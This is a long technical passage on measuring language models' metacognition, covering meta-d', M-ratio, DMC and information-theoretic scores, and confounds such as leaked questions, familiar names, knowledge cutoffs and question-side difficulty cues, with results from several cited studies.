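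The calculation comes from signal detection theory, which researchers developed to study perception. Maniscalco and Lau introduced the measure, meta-d', in 2012 and describe it fully in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (2014). Meta-d' applies to tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative.

The theory assumes that each sentence produces a single number inside the model, *x*, which is the evidence that the sentence is positive. This evidence is noisy. It follows a normal curve across negative sentences and another normal curve of the same width, further to the right, across positive sentences. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d'. Zero is midway between the peaks, so they lie at −d'/2 and +d'/2.

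The model answers "positive" when *x* is above a decision criterion, *c*, and "negative" otherwise. A model that leans towards "negative" has a *c* above zero. Both quantities can be calculated from the answers alone:

d' = *z*(HR) − *z*(FAR)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(HR) + *z*(FAR)]

HR is the share of positive sentences that the model calls positive, and FAR is the share of negative sentences that it calls positive. The first formula looks like the one for Type 2 d', but its rates are calculated separately for positive and negative sentences, not for right and wrong answers.

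Modelling confidence only requires adding more criteria to the same scale. With two levels of confidence, there is one confidence criterion above *c* and another below it, and the observer reports high confidence when *x* is above the upper one or below the lower one. This observer is "ideal" in that it rates its confidence using exactly the evidence that produced its answer.

Its Type 2 rates then follow from d' and the criteria. For "positive" answers, with a confidence criterion *c*₂:

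Type 2 hit rate = [1 − Φ(*c*₂ − d'/2)] ÷ [1 − Φ(*c* − d'/2)]

Type 2 false-alarm rate = [1 − Φ(*c*₂ + d'/2)] ÷ [1 − Φ(*c* + d'/2)]

Φ(*y*) is the share of a standard normal curve below *y*. Maniscalco and Lau give an example in which d' is 2, *c* is 0 and the confidence criteria are at −1 and 1. Of the positive sentences, 84% produce evidence above 0 and 50% produce evidence above 1, so the Type 2 hit rate is 0.50 ÷ 0.84 = 0.59. Of the negative sentences, 15.9% produce evidence above 0 and 2.3% produce evidence above 1, so the Type 2 false-alarm rate is 0.023 ÷ 0.159 = 0.14. The rates for "negative" answers are the same by symmetry.

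The table shows the same calculation for d' values of 1 and 3, with the same criteria. The AUROC row applies to an observer who reports confidence on a continuous scale.

| | d' = 1 | d' = 2 | d' = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69% | 84% | 93% |
| Type 2 hit rate | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Type 2 false-alarm rate | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Type 2 d' | 0.65 | 1.30 | 1.97 |
| Type 2 AUROC | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

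All three observers make full use of their evidence, so none has better metacognition in the sense relevant here. But Type 2 d' triples from left to right, and AUROC rises from mediocre to excellent.

To find meta-d', researchers run the calculation in reverse. They start from the observed confidence ratings and work out what d' an ideal observer would need to produce them. Suppose a model has a d' of 2, but gives high confidence to 45% of its right answers and 22% of its wrong ones. Those are the rates of the ideal observer in the first column, so the model's meta-d' is 1. Metacognitive efficiency is the ratio of the two:

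M-ratio = meta-d' ÷ d' = 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5

An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence separates right from wrong answers as well as the evidence behind the answers allows. Fleming and Lau interpret a value of 0.7 to mean that 30% of that evidence is lost between the answer and the confidence rating. The ratio can exceed 1 if the model gains information after answering, for example by noticing a mistake.

Real ratings usually have more than two levels and never fit the curves exactly. Software therefore searches for the meta-d' and confidence criteria that make the observed ratings most probable, while holding *c* ÷ d' at its observed value. It fits the ratings for each answer separately, which matters when an observer reports high confidence more readily in one answer than in the other. If the confidence criteria in Maniscalco and Lau's example move to −1.5 and 0.76, the observer loses no evidence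 and meta-d' stays at 2, but the overall Type 2 d' falls from 1.30 to 1.16.

### Three models on three tasks

Servajean and Servajean used this method to test GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks. The models judged a sentence's sentiment, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Each model judged 10,000 sentences per task, or 20,000 for sentiment, where d' was above 3 and errors were scarce.

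| Task | Model | d' | M-ratio | Type 2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

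All nine M-ratios are below 1, ranging from 0.65 to 0.90, so the models' confidence ratings reflected much of the available evidence but not all of it. The effect of the correction is clearest for GPT-5. Its M-ratio is nearly the same on sentiment as on speech or writing, while its AUROC drops from 0.87 to 0.73, which on its own would suggest a serious decline in self-monitoring. Across the nine conditions, AUROC and d' had a rank correlation of 0.9, so ranking by AUROC was close to ranking by Type 1 sensitivity.

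Some differences remain after the correction. Mistral's M-ratio falls from 0.90 on sentiment to 0.69 on missing words, and Servajean and Servajean found this drop too large to attribute to chance.

To show that the choice of statistic can reverse a conclusion, they compared DeepSeek on sentiment with Mistral on speech or writing. DeepSeek has the higher AUROC (0.80 against 0.67), but Mistral has the higher M-ratio (0.77 against 0.69), although the 95% intervals for M-ratio overlap slightly. The same results also show a clearer reversal, between DeepSeek on sentiment and GPT-5 on speech or writing. GPT-5 has a higher M-ratio (0.87 against 0.69) and a lower AUROC (0.73 against 0.80), and the intervals don't overlap on either measure.

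These reversals come from comparing different models on different tasks. When the models did the same task, AUROC and M-ratio mostly led to the same conclusions, partly because the models' d' values were usually similar. Someone choosing between two models of similar ability for one job may therefore lose little by using AUROC. The correction matters more when comparing easy tasks with hard ones, or strong models with weak ones.

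Coarse ratings are a second cause of low AUROC in this experiment, because when many answers share the same rating, the ties pull AUROC towards 0.5. The models used the whole five-point scale only for sentiment, and Mistral used essentially two points on the other tasks. Mistral's AUROC of 0.55 on missing words probably reflects coarse ratings as well as a low d'. The correlation of 0.9 may also be partly due to the easiest task having the most varied ratings.

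### How well the correction works

In theory, the M-ratio is independent of accuracy and of any tendency to report high confidence. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures for this independence, using six datasets from people doing two-choice perception tasks, such as judging whether a display contained more X's or O's.

Rahnev first checked whether the measures respond to metacognition at all, by lowering the confidence ratings a point on some right answers and raising them a point on some wrong ones. All 17 measures fell, as valid measures should. In the largest dataset used for this test, altering 2% of the trials reduced average meta-d' from 1.14 to 0.98, and altering 6% reduced it to 0.72.

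Rahnev then compared scores from easier and harder versions of the same task, and scores from the same ratings recoded to be higher or lower overall. The table gives the average effects for seven of the measures in standardised units (Cohen's *d*), where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. A measure that was independent of both task difficulty and the overall level of the ratings would have zeros in both columns.

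| Measure | Effect of an easier task | Effect of higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| meta-d' | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| Type 2 AUROC | 2.29 | 0.51 |
| meta-d' minus d' | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| AUROC ÷ AUROC expected from d' and *c* | −0.39 | 0.09 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 |
| meta-noise | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| meta-uncertainty | 0.06 | 0.27 |

Meta-d' depends on task difficulty as much as AUROC does, because it measures sensitivity and not efficiency. Dividing it by d' removes most of the dependence but slightly overcorrects, so people score a little lower on easier tasks. Subtracting d' overcorrects more. The last two measures come from explicit models of how confidence goes wrong. Meta-noise estimates the random noise that affects confidence ratings but not answers, and meta-uncertainty estimates how unsure people are about the reliability of their own evidence. Meta-uncertainty appears to depend least on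 task difficulty, but it was also the least precise of the 17 measures, and noise can hide a measure's dependence on difficulty.

A preference for one of the two answers had no clear effect on any measure, but that experiment had only ten participants. Rahnev concluded that no measure is perfect and that the M-ratio is still a good default. He also recommended using more than one measure, ideally with opposite biases. For instance, the M-ratio rises with overall confidence and meta-noise falls with it, so a difference that appears on both is unlikely to come from confidence bias.

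Some of Rahnev's practical advice is hard to follow with language models. The M-ratio becomes unstable when d' is close to zero, because the calculation divides by d', so Rahnev suggests a d' above 1, or accuracy above about 69%. Very high accuracy is also a problem, and Rahnev excluded people who scored above 95%. GPT-5 and DeepSeek came close to that cutoff on sentiment, where they reached a d' of 3.24, which corresponds to accuracy of almost 95%. Rahnev also recommends keeping every trial at the same difficulty, but language benchmarks almost always mix difficulties.

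Questions of mixed difficulty can inflate the M-ratio. In *Metacognitive Information Theory*, Dayan (2023) considers an extreme case in which the observer either knows the answer for certain or guesses, and can tell which it is doing. Suppose such an observer knows 68% of the answers and flips a coin for the other 32%. Half of the guesses are correct, so its accuracy is 84%, the same as that of an ideal observer with a d' of 2. If it reports high confidence only when it knows the answer, its Type 2 hit rate is 0.68 ÷ 0.84 = 0.81 and its false-alarm rate is zero. The ideal observer in the earlier table had rates of 0.59 and 0.14, so this observer's M-ratio would be far above 1.

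Recalling a fact may be more like either knowing the answer or guessing than like judging evidence drawn from one of two overlapping distributions. If so, a high M-ratio would partly reflect the kind of task. Rahnev therefore warns against automatically treating a ratio below 1 as lost evidence, or one above 1 as extra evidence.

### DMC and its stable scores

Wang and colleagues built a similar correction specifically for language models. They call it DMC, after their paper's title, and it has four steps:

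1. Turn each multiple-choice question into two-choice questions by pairing the correct option with each incorrect one, and present every pair in both orders. A question with four options becomes six questions.
2. Have the model answer each question, obtain a confidence score and sort the scores into a small number of levels.
3. Calculate the model's actual sensitivity, *d̂*, and its decision criterion from the answers.
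4. Fit a second signal detection model to the confidence ratings, keeping the same decision criterion and requiring accuracy to rise with each level of confidence. This gives *d\**, the sensitivity that an optimal rater would need to produce those ratings.

The DMC score is *d\** ÷ *d̂*, which is essentially an M-ratio. Servajean and Servajean also describe the method as closely related to meta-d', under different terminology. One difference is that DMC minimises the squared gap between observed and predicted rates, whereas the usual meta-d' method maximises the probability of the ratings. The requirement that accuracy rise with confidence adds little, because properly ordered criteria on two normal curves of equal width already guarantee it.

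The main evidence for DMC is that its scores are stable across datasets. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on eight datasets, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and business ethics, with six ways of obtaining confidence. They calculated each statistic's coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) across the datasets. The coefficient was between 0.005 and 0.009 for DMC, compared with 0.26 to 0.73 for ECE, the Brier score and AUROC. They take this to show that DMC has separated metacognition from task difficulty.

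Stability is a weak test of that, because a formula that returned 0.32 for every dataset would have a coefficient of zero and measure nothing. The argument also assumes that GPT-3.5's metacognition is the same in all eight subjects, which a good measure should help to find out. Other results suggest that metacognition can vary. Mistral's M-ratio changed considerably between tasks in Servajean and Servajean's experiment. Cacioli, using a measure described below, found that Gemma-2's confidence was more than three times as informative about pop culture as about science and technology. Neither result concerns GPT-3.5, but both are reasons not to require a measure to be almost constant across subjects.

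The DMC scores may be too stable. When Wang and colleagues simply asked GPT-3.5 for its confidence, its scores on the eight datasets all fell between 0.319 and 0.328. Even with 10,000 sentences, Servajean and Servajean's estimate of GPT-5's M-ratio on speech or writing had a 95% interval of 0.81 to 0.92. Seven of the eight DMC datasets contain at most a few hundred original questions each, and four of those seven are single subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Sampling error alone should have spread the scores far more widely, even if GPT-3.5's underlying ability were the same on every dataset.

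The AUROC comparison is also puzzling. If AUROC lies between 0.5 and 1 on all eight datasets, its coefficient of variation can't exceed about 0.38, but Wang and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.73 when GPT-3.5 stated its confidence directly. Either GPT-3.5 had a strong tendency to state higher confidence for wrong answers than for right ones on some datasets, or the calculation was not the usual one.

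There is better evidence that DMC responds to something real. GPT-3.5's average score rose from 0.32 with directly stated confidence to 0.60 with agreement between repeated samples, which is plausible because stated confidence tends to be too high. Across nine combinations of model and confidence method, higher DMC scores also went with better results on a test that allowed models to abstain. However, accuracy affects those results too, so they do not show that DMC separates metacognition from accuracy. Rahnev's test of damaging the ratings would be more direct. Another more direct test would be to change only the difficulty of the questions, keeping the subject and confidence method fixed, and check that the score stays the same.

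### Questions without two answers

Most questions that people ask chatbots have no fixed pair of answers. If a model has to say who wrote a novel, there are no normal curves for "S1" and "S2" and no decision criterion between them. This leaves d' undefined in the ordinary sense, so the ratio meta-d'/d' can't be calculated.

Researchers can apply the method to such questions by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two kinds of stimulus and the confidence ratings as the responses. Cacioli tried this in an earlier version of the four-model study and later abandoned it. In a genuine two-choice task, d' comes from the answers and meta-d' from the ratings. In this adapted version, both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does. The small departures from 1 reflected the ratio between the spread of confidence on wrong answers and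 its spread on right ones, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

Converting the questions to two-choice form, as DMC does, avoids this but changes the task. A model that can't recall a novelist's name may still pick it out of two options. The result would measure how well the model monitors recognition, which may differ from how well it monitors recall.

Dayan's alternative is to measure how much confidence reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right. It needs no curves and no d', so it works for any number of possible answers. The uncertainty of an event with probability *p*, in bits, is

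*h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

It is 1 bit for a coin flip and 0 for a certainty. Before seeing the confidence rating, the uncertainty about correctness is *h*(accuracy). Afterwards, it is the average of *h*(accuracy at each confidence level), weighted by the share of answers at that level. The difference is the mutual information between confidence and correctness. Cacioli divides it by the original uncertainty:

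metacognitive information = (uncertainty before − uncertainty after) ÷ uncertainty before

The score is 0 if confidence reveals nothing about correctness and 1 if it reveals everything. In Dayan's example, a person judged the tilt of striped patches 998 times and was right 855 times. The person was right on 415 of 420 high-confidence trials and 440 of 578 low-confidence ones.

- Uncertainty before: *h*(855/998) = 0.593 bits
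- Uncertainty after high confidence: *h*(415/420) = 0.093 bits
- Uncertainty after low confidence: *h*(440/578) = 0.793 bits
- Average uncertainty after: 0.421 × 0.093 + 0.579 × 0.793 = 0.498 bits

Confidence removed about 0.09 bits of uncertainty, or 16% of the original amount. The same calculation on the TriviaQA results in the previous section gives about 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6% for GPT 5.2 and 2% for Gemini 3 Flash. The models rank in the same order as they do by Type 2 d', but Gemini is further behind.

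Estimates of mutual information are too high in small samples, because random variation makes accuracy differ between confidence levels even when confidence is unrelated to accuracy. With eight confidence levels and 100 questions, chance adds roughly 0.05 bits. To correct for this, researchers shuffle the confidence ratings among the answers, which destroys any real relationship, and recalculate the information. Cacioli did this 2,000 times for each estimate and subtracted the average. The correction is tiny with thousands of questions per model, but on a short test it could be larger than the effect being measured.

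Fitousi (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, describes the approach as treating confidence judgements as a communication system in which an "actor" answers the question and a "rater" passes on information about whether the answer is right. On this view, finer ratings deserve credit, and Dayan considers it an advantage that the score can rise with the number of confidence levels. Evaluators therefore need to use the same number of levels for every model they compare.

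The labels on those levels do not affect the score. A model that was consistently more confident in its wrong answers would score as highly as one that was more confident in its correct answers, since a user who knew about the reversal could extract the same information. Cacioli therefore also checked that accuracy rose with confidence, and it did for all four models on both sets of questions.

The more serious limitation is that metacognitive information does not fully correct for accuracy. Dividing by the original uncertainty adjusts for an accurate model having less uncertainty to remove, but not for a weak model having less evidence with which to remove it. With continuous confidence, the ideal observers in the earlier table would score about 6% at a d' of 1, 19% at 2 and 32% at 3, although they all have an M-ratio of 1. In Cacioli's data, metacognitive information ranked the four models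 in the same order as AUROC.

Dayan offers another version that divides the information by what an ideal observer with the same d' would provide. It largely agrees with the M-ratio when the rater has little information beyond what produced the answer, but it needs a d', which isn't available for open-ended questions. For these questions, researchers can still reduce the effect of accuracy by comparing models on question sets where their accuracy is similar, much as psychologists adjust the difficulty for each participant.

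## Can memorised knowledge pass for self-knowledge?

Two models with the same accuracy and the same M-ratio can form their confidence ratings in different ways. One may check whether it can retrieve an answer, while the other may recognise the question from its training data, find a name in it familiar, recall that people think the topic is hard, or repeat what it has read about the weaknesses of chatbots. These shortcuts all rely on memory, and any of them can produce a decent score. Evaluators can't detect them from the statistics, which use only the answers and the confidence ratings, so they have to choose questions that expose them.

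### Leaked questions

Contamination raises the Type 2 score only if the model's confidence also goes up on the leaked questions. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right and answers "Yes, I know" for 60% of those and 40% of the ones it gets wrong, which gives a Type 2 d' of 0.51. Now suppose 300 of the questions leak into its training data, half of which it would otherwise have got wrong. It answers all 300 correctly and says Yes to each. Its hit rate rises to 510/650 = 0.78 and its false-alarm rate stays at 140/350 = 0.40. Its d' therefore roughly doubles to 1.04, although it is no better than before at judging whether it knows the answers to the other 700 questions.

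Correcting for accuracy would not remove this effect. A model that is certain of its answers to the leaked questions and unsure of the rest resembles Dayan's observer, who either knows the answer or guesses. Mixing known answers with guesses in this way inflates the M-ratio.

Leaked questions don't always raise AUROC, though. When Fu and colleagues trained models on facts, accuracy rose but AUROC mostly fell, so a model can store an answer without becoming more confident in it. Evaluators therefore can't correct for contamination by subtracting a fixed amount, and have to score leaked and clean questions separately or write new ones.

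New questions can come from recent events. *FinCutBench* (2026), a continually updated benchmark, uses a monthly bank of questions about financial facts to find where a model's knowledge ends. A program can also generate questions that are very unlikely to appear in any training set, such as multiplications of large random numbers. Neither method can fully replace trivia in a test of monitoring. If every question is about last week, the model should nearly always judge that it doesn't know the answer, and multiplication tests calculation rather than recall. Rewording old questions is a reasonable compromise, because it disguises the test item but still asks about a fact the model could have learned.

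Finance researchers have a similar problem, which they call lookahead bias. A model that seems to predict a past stock return may instead remember it. *Lookahead Bias in Large Language Models* (Engelberg, He and colleagues, 2026) surveys two remedies. One is to remove identifying details from the text so that the model can't link it to its training data. The other is to train models only on text from before the period in question. Removing names could work for a test of reasoning, where the question contains what the model needs, but a trivia question usually can't be answered without its names. Training on older text is sound in principle but expensive, and the models researchers have built this way so far are small.

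### Familiar names and difficult topics

Cue familiarity is the feeling of knowing an answer because the words of the question are familiar. Park and colleagues cite a related illusion in people. In an experiment by Rhodes and Castel, people were more confident of remembering words printed in large type, but this confidence had no meaningful relationship to what they later remembered.

The name Marie Curie appears often in training data, and a language model can probably say where she was born. A model that predicted it could answer any question containing a familiar name would get a positive Type 2 d' and a decent AUROC on ordinary trivia, without trying to retrieve any answers. This rule would fail on obscure questions about famous people, such as who Marie Curie's dentist was. Evaluators can detect it by writing several questions about the same person, some easy and some obscure, and measuring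 sensitivity within each set, where the name doesn't help because every question shares it.

Beliefs about which topics are hard inflate the same statistics whenever a test mixes topics. Park and colleagues looked for such beliefs by testing models they had trained on TriviaQA with three other sets of questions. The smallest model's Type 2 d' was well above its original level on all three (on FreebaseQA, 1.12 against 0.30). This is good evidence against habits specific to TriviaQA, but weaker evidence against beliefs about topics, because a belief that films are easier than medieval history would help in any trivia quiz. Measuring sensitivity within each topic would control for these beliefs more directly.

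Nobody can have memorised the answers to fictional questions, but on their own these questions reward cue familiarity, which means judging whether you know an answer by how familiar the question looks. Griot and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, used a medical benchmark that includes questions about a fictional organ and questions too damaged to answer. A model may confidently answer a question about the organ because the exam style is familiar, or decline it only because a word is unfamiliar, without having searched its memory.

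Damaged questions are better at exposing memorisation, provided the original is a well-known exam question, because a model that has memorised the original may answer as if the question were intact. However, the correct response to both kinds of question is always to decline, so evaluators must mix them with answerable questions. Otherwise, a model that declines everything would get full marks.

### Teaching a model invented facts

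Park and colleagues taught one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, some of the facts in FictionalQA, a set of questions and answers about invented events. They tested the model on the questions before it had learned any of the facts, then trained it on half of the question-and-answer pairs. Finally, they trained it to judge its own knowledge, using only real trivia. The training never included a "Do you know the answer?" question about the invented events.

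| Stage | Accuracy | Raw agreement | Raw agreement if always No | Type 2 d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.45% | 76.18% | 98.55% | 0.23 |
| After learning the facts | 51.64% | 53.92% | 48.36% | 0.20 |
| After self-knowledge training | 51.09% | 48.97% | 48.91% | 0.65 |

The original model knew none of the facts, and Park and colleagues attribute its 1.45% accuracy to accidental matches with generic keywords. Its raw agreement was 76%, the highest of the three stages, because it usually answered No and its answers to the factual questions were almost always wrong. But the published figures imply that it still answered Yes to about 23% of questions about events it could not have known about.

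Learning the facts raised this model's accuracy by 50 percentage points but left its Type 2 score, d', almost unchanged. This is close to a direct test of contamination, since the researchers deliberately put the questions and answers into the training data. The comparison is rough because the original d' depends on very few accidentally correct answers.

Self-knowledge training then raised d' from 0.20 to 0.65 with almost no change in accuracy. Park and colleagues conclude that the training linked the model's self-reports to its newly acquired knowledge, independently of cue familiarity. The trivia could not have taught the model which invented facts it knew, so if the increase is real, some more general ability or habit must have carried over.

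The model may only have been recognising familiar questions. Before the experiment, all the invented names were equally strange, but training on half of the pairs made some questions familiar. An accuracy of 51% is about what we would expect if the model had learned that half and little else. If so, a model that answered Yes to any question it had seen before would score well without checking whether it could produce the answer. Researchers could test this by adding questions that the model sees during training without their answers. If it later answers Yes to those too, it is recognising the questions.

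The raw agreement in the last row is only 0.06 percentage points above the score for always answering No. With a d' of 0.65, this implies that the model answered Yes to fewer than one question in a thousand, although it knew the answers to half of them. On real trivia, the same kind of training left it answering Yes 38% of the time. Unless the published figures contain an error, the d' of 0.65 may depend on a handful of answers, and a few more false alarms could have removed most of the improvement. The model would also be useless as a guide to its own new knowledge, because it would deny having nearly all of it.

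With more Yes answers, this experiment on one small model would show that the effect is possible, but not how common it is or whether it occurs in larger models without special training. Park and colleagues also tried two standard reinforcement-learning methods in place of their own, but both made the model forget almost all of the invented facts before it had learned to judge them, which left nothing to compare.

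### Questions on either side of the cutoff

A model's training data ends at its knowledge cutoff date. Questions about events before and after that date naturally mix things the model could have learned with things it could not. They also create another shortcut, because a model that has learned its own cutoff can use the date in the question to predict whether it knows the answer.

For example, suppose a model correctly answers 80% of 800 questions from before the cutoff, and 25% of 200 later questions by guessing. If its self-assessment is Yes for every older question and No for every newer one, its hit rate is 640/690 = 0.93 and its false-alarm rate is 160/310 = 0.52. Its Type 2 d' is then 1.42, higher than that of any model in Park and colleagues' main test, even though its self-assessments don't distinguish errors from correct answers among the older questions.

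Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, provide the data to check for this. They collected 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, covering economic statistics, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. One prompt asked a model to pick the correct value from four options (three for the Federal Reserve). A separate prompt listed each value twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value", where the value was the model's best guess.

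A model could also answer correctly without knowing the fact, because economic figures change slowly. Repeating last month's value was enough to pick the right option for 47% of the numerical facts, so Qian and colleagues left these out when measuring knowledge. For Federal Reserve decisions, where "unchanged" was right in 78% of months, they gave rises, cuts and unchanged months equal weight. Guessing would then score about 27%.

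| Model | Accuracy | Share of "I know" | Accuracy on "I know" facts | Accuracy on "I do not know" facts | Average gap within periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% | 18 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% | 8 points |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% | 39 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% | 28 points |

The last column compares only facts from the same period, using five-year blocks before 2021 and half-years afterwards. This shrinks the overall gap from 34 points to 18 for GPT-5 and from 17 to 8 for DeepSeek, so about half of these two models' apparent self-knowledge disappears when the date can't help them. GPT-4o keeps most of its gap and Llama nearly all of it. All four gaps are still clearly above zero, so the models' claims contain some information about individual facts.

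Llama's claims also extended beyond its knowledge. Its accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but its claims of knowledge continued until early 2023, seven quarters later. Its developer gives December 2023 as the cutoff. The model may have learned roughly when its training data ended but retained few financial facts from the last two years. If so, claims based on the date would be wrong for the period where users most need a warning. GPT-5's knowledge and claims both ended in the third quarter of 2024, matching its official cutoff, so its results can't show whether its claims were based on the date or on the facts it had retained.

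Qian and colleagues emphasise the opposite problem: GPT-5 correctly answered 61% of the questions about facts it had said it didn't know. For example, it said it didn't know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then chose the correct price, $55.51. This is a serious problem for anyone testing financial forecasts on past data, because a remembered price would look like a successful prediction. It is weaker evidence of poor metacognition. A person who can't recall a share price may still recognise it among four options, and "I do not know this value" would be a fair description of her memory. GPT-5 got 59% of share prices right while claiming to know only 5%, which looks like a strict standard for "I know". In the terms used earlier, that is a metacognitive bias, and it is little evidence of how sensitive the model's metacognition is.

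Instructions can change a model's claims about its knowledge without changing the knowledge itself. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the end of the previous month, its claims to know the outcome in advance fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. The model was arguably following the instruction, since nobody could have known the outcome on that date. But an evaluator who used those claims to decide which facts the model had memorised would get the wrong answer.

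Qian and colleagues also tried the finance researchers' remedy of using models trained only on older text. These models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, scored between 25% and 30% both before and after their cutoffs. They knew almost none of the facts, so their results can't show whether they would recognise the ones they knew.

### What models have read about models

A model can score better on calibration or sensitivity by repeating descriptions of chatbots from its training data, such as that they miscount letters, whenever those descriptions happen to fit. Evaluators can detect this by testing abilities on which a model differs from its predecessors. If newer models can count letters but still report low confidence on letter-counting tasks, that low confidence probably comes from descriptions of older models.

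Models' disclaimers about themselves also depend on formatting. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, tested eight open models with and without the chat template, the standard markup that separates a user's messages from the model's. With the template, phrases such as "I'm just an AI" became more common and those such as "I feel" less common. In three of the models, Maczan found a direction in the activations that produced the disclaimers even without the template. The experiment examined how models describe themselves, not their confidence in particular answers, but it is a reason to run a confidence test in both formats before drawing strong conclusions from a modest self-description.

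In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) reports what he labels quick experimental results from asking recent models about themselves more directly. Without the system prompt that normally identifies them, models from OpenAI and Anthropic could name their family, such as ChatGPT or Claude, but not their tier or version. He also asked models to estimate their score on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Recent models guessed too low, and Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, gave a similar estimate to Haiku 5.5, from its small-model tier.

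The models barely changed their estimates after getting free web access and the ability to write code to test themselves. Most of the changes came from models working out their cutoff and inferring that they must be later models. Variengien suggests that the models' view of themselves comes more from descriptions of earlier models in the training data than from their own behaviour, even though developers train them on millions of attempts at very hard tasks.

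That would explain why a strong model and a weaker one gave similar estimates, since both have read about the same predecessors. A simpler possible explanation is the models' out-of-date information about how the index works and what scores are now typical, both of which a model must know to estimate its score. A model might have a fair idea of which problems it can solve and still place itself too low on the scale. Asking the model for its chance of success on particular tasks would avoid this difficulty.

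An earlier study, *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked about particular tasks and found the opposite error. Every model it tested, including GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet models, was overconfident, though most were somewhat better than chance at telling which tasks they could do. The two studies used different models and questions, so they do not show that models have gone from overconfidence to modesty. Both found that models learn little about themselves from experience. In the earlier study, most models became only slightly less overconfident after seeing their own failures.

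### When using memory counts as metacognition

One could object that this is the wrong standard. A person who is sure of the capital of France because she remembers learning it is relying on memory, but she still knows that she knows it. A language model's knowledge of trivia is almost entirely memorised, so it seems a test should measure whether the model knows what it has memorised.

The objection is right when the model remembers the answer itself. If a model retrieves all or part of an answer and bases its confidence on how the retrieval went, it is monitoring its own knowledge. The confounds are memories of other things that tend to accompany knowing the answer. Deleting one fact from a model, and changing nothing else, would separate the two. Confidence that depends on the stored answer should fall, while confidence that depends on the topic's reputation, the date in the question or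 remarks about chatbots would stay the same, leaving the model confidently wrong.

By this standard, high confidence on a leaked question can be good monitoring, because the model has the answer and its confidence reflects that. But contamination makes the test result a poor guide to how the model will do on other questions. An evaluator who reports a d' of 1.04 for the model with 300 leaked questions is describing performance that its users will never see.

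A model's accurate beliefs about its cutoff or its weak subjects are also useful. An evaluator can count them as self-knowledge without claiming that the test measures privileged access, since an outsider could hold the same beliefs.

Familiarity is the hardest case because it is information about the model's own state, yet an outsider can guess it fairly well. How familiar a name is depends on what a particular model has learned, but it can be estimated from how famous the person is. Familiarity also concerns the question rather than the answer, so deleting Marie Curie's birthplace from a model would leave her name as familiar as before. A model that uses familiarity can reasonably be credited with monitoring which names it has encountered, but showing that it can tell which facts it knows about those people requires separate evidence.

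## Is the model reading its own state or judging the question?

A model can get a high Type 2 d' just by judging how hard each question looks, as in the earlier example of 50 easy and 50 hard questions. Correcting the score for overall accuracy does not remove this shortcut. Suppose half the questions on a two-choice test are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones right. Its accuracy is 75%, which corresponds to a d' of 1.35. It reports high confidence on every easy question and low confidence on every hard one, so its Type 2 hit rate is 0.475 ÷ 0.75 = 0.63 and its false-alarm rate is 0.025 ÷ 0.25 = 0.10. An ideal observer would need a d' of about 2.45 to produce those ratings, so the model's M-ratio is about 1.8. The ratings reflect only how hard the questions are, yet they produce a score that looks like outstanding self-knowledge.

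Question-side cues are features of a question, such as topic, length and format, that predict its difficulty without using information about the model's own state. To control for them, researchers can measure how well the question alone predicts errors, remove the cues' effect statistically, or test whether a second model predicts the first model's performance as well as the first model does.

### Predicting errors from the question alone

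In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) trained a classifier to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer factual questions correctly, using no information from inside Llama. Its only input was a numerical summary of each question, produced by a language model with 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to have stored many of the answers. The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six sets of questions.

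The highest score was on ParaRel, where Llama's accuracy varied greatly by topic. Seo and colleagues compared the classifier with a probe trained on Llama's own activations, then repeated the comparison with training and test questions from different topics.

| ParaRel questions | Question only | Probe on Llama's activations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same topics in training and test | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
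| Different topics | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |

The question alone was enough to achieve most of the probe's score of 0.888, although a score that high would normally be taken as evidence of good self-knowledge. Both the probe's score and the question-only score fell on new topics, but the question-only score fell further, so the activations contained some information that the question's text did not.

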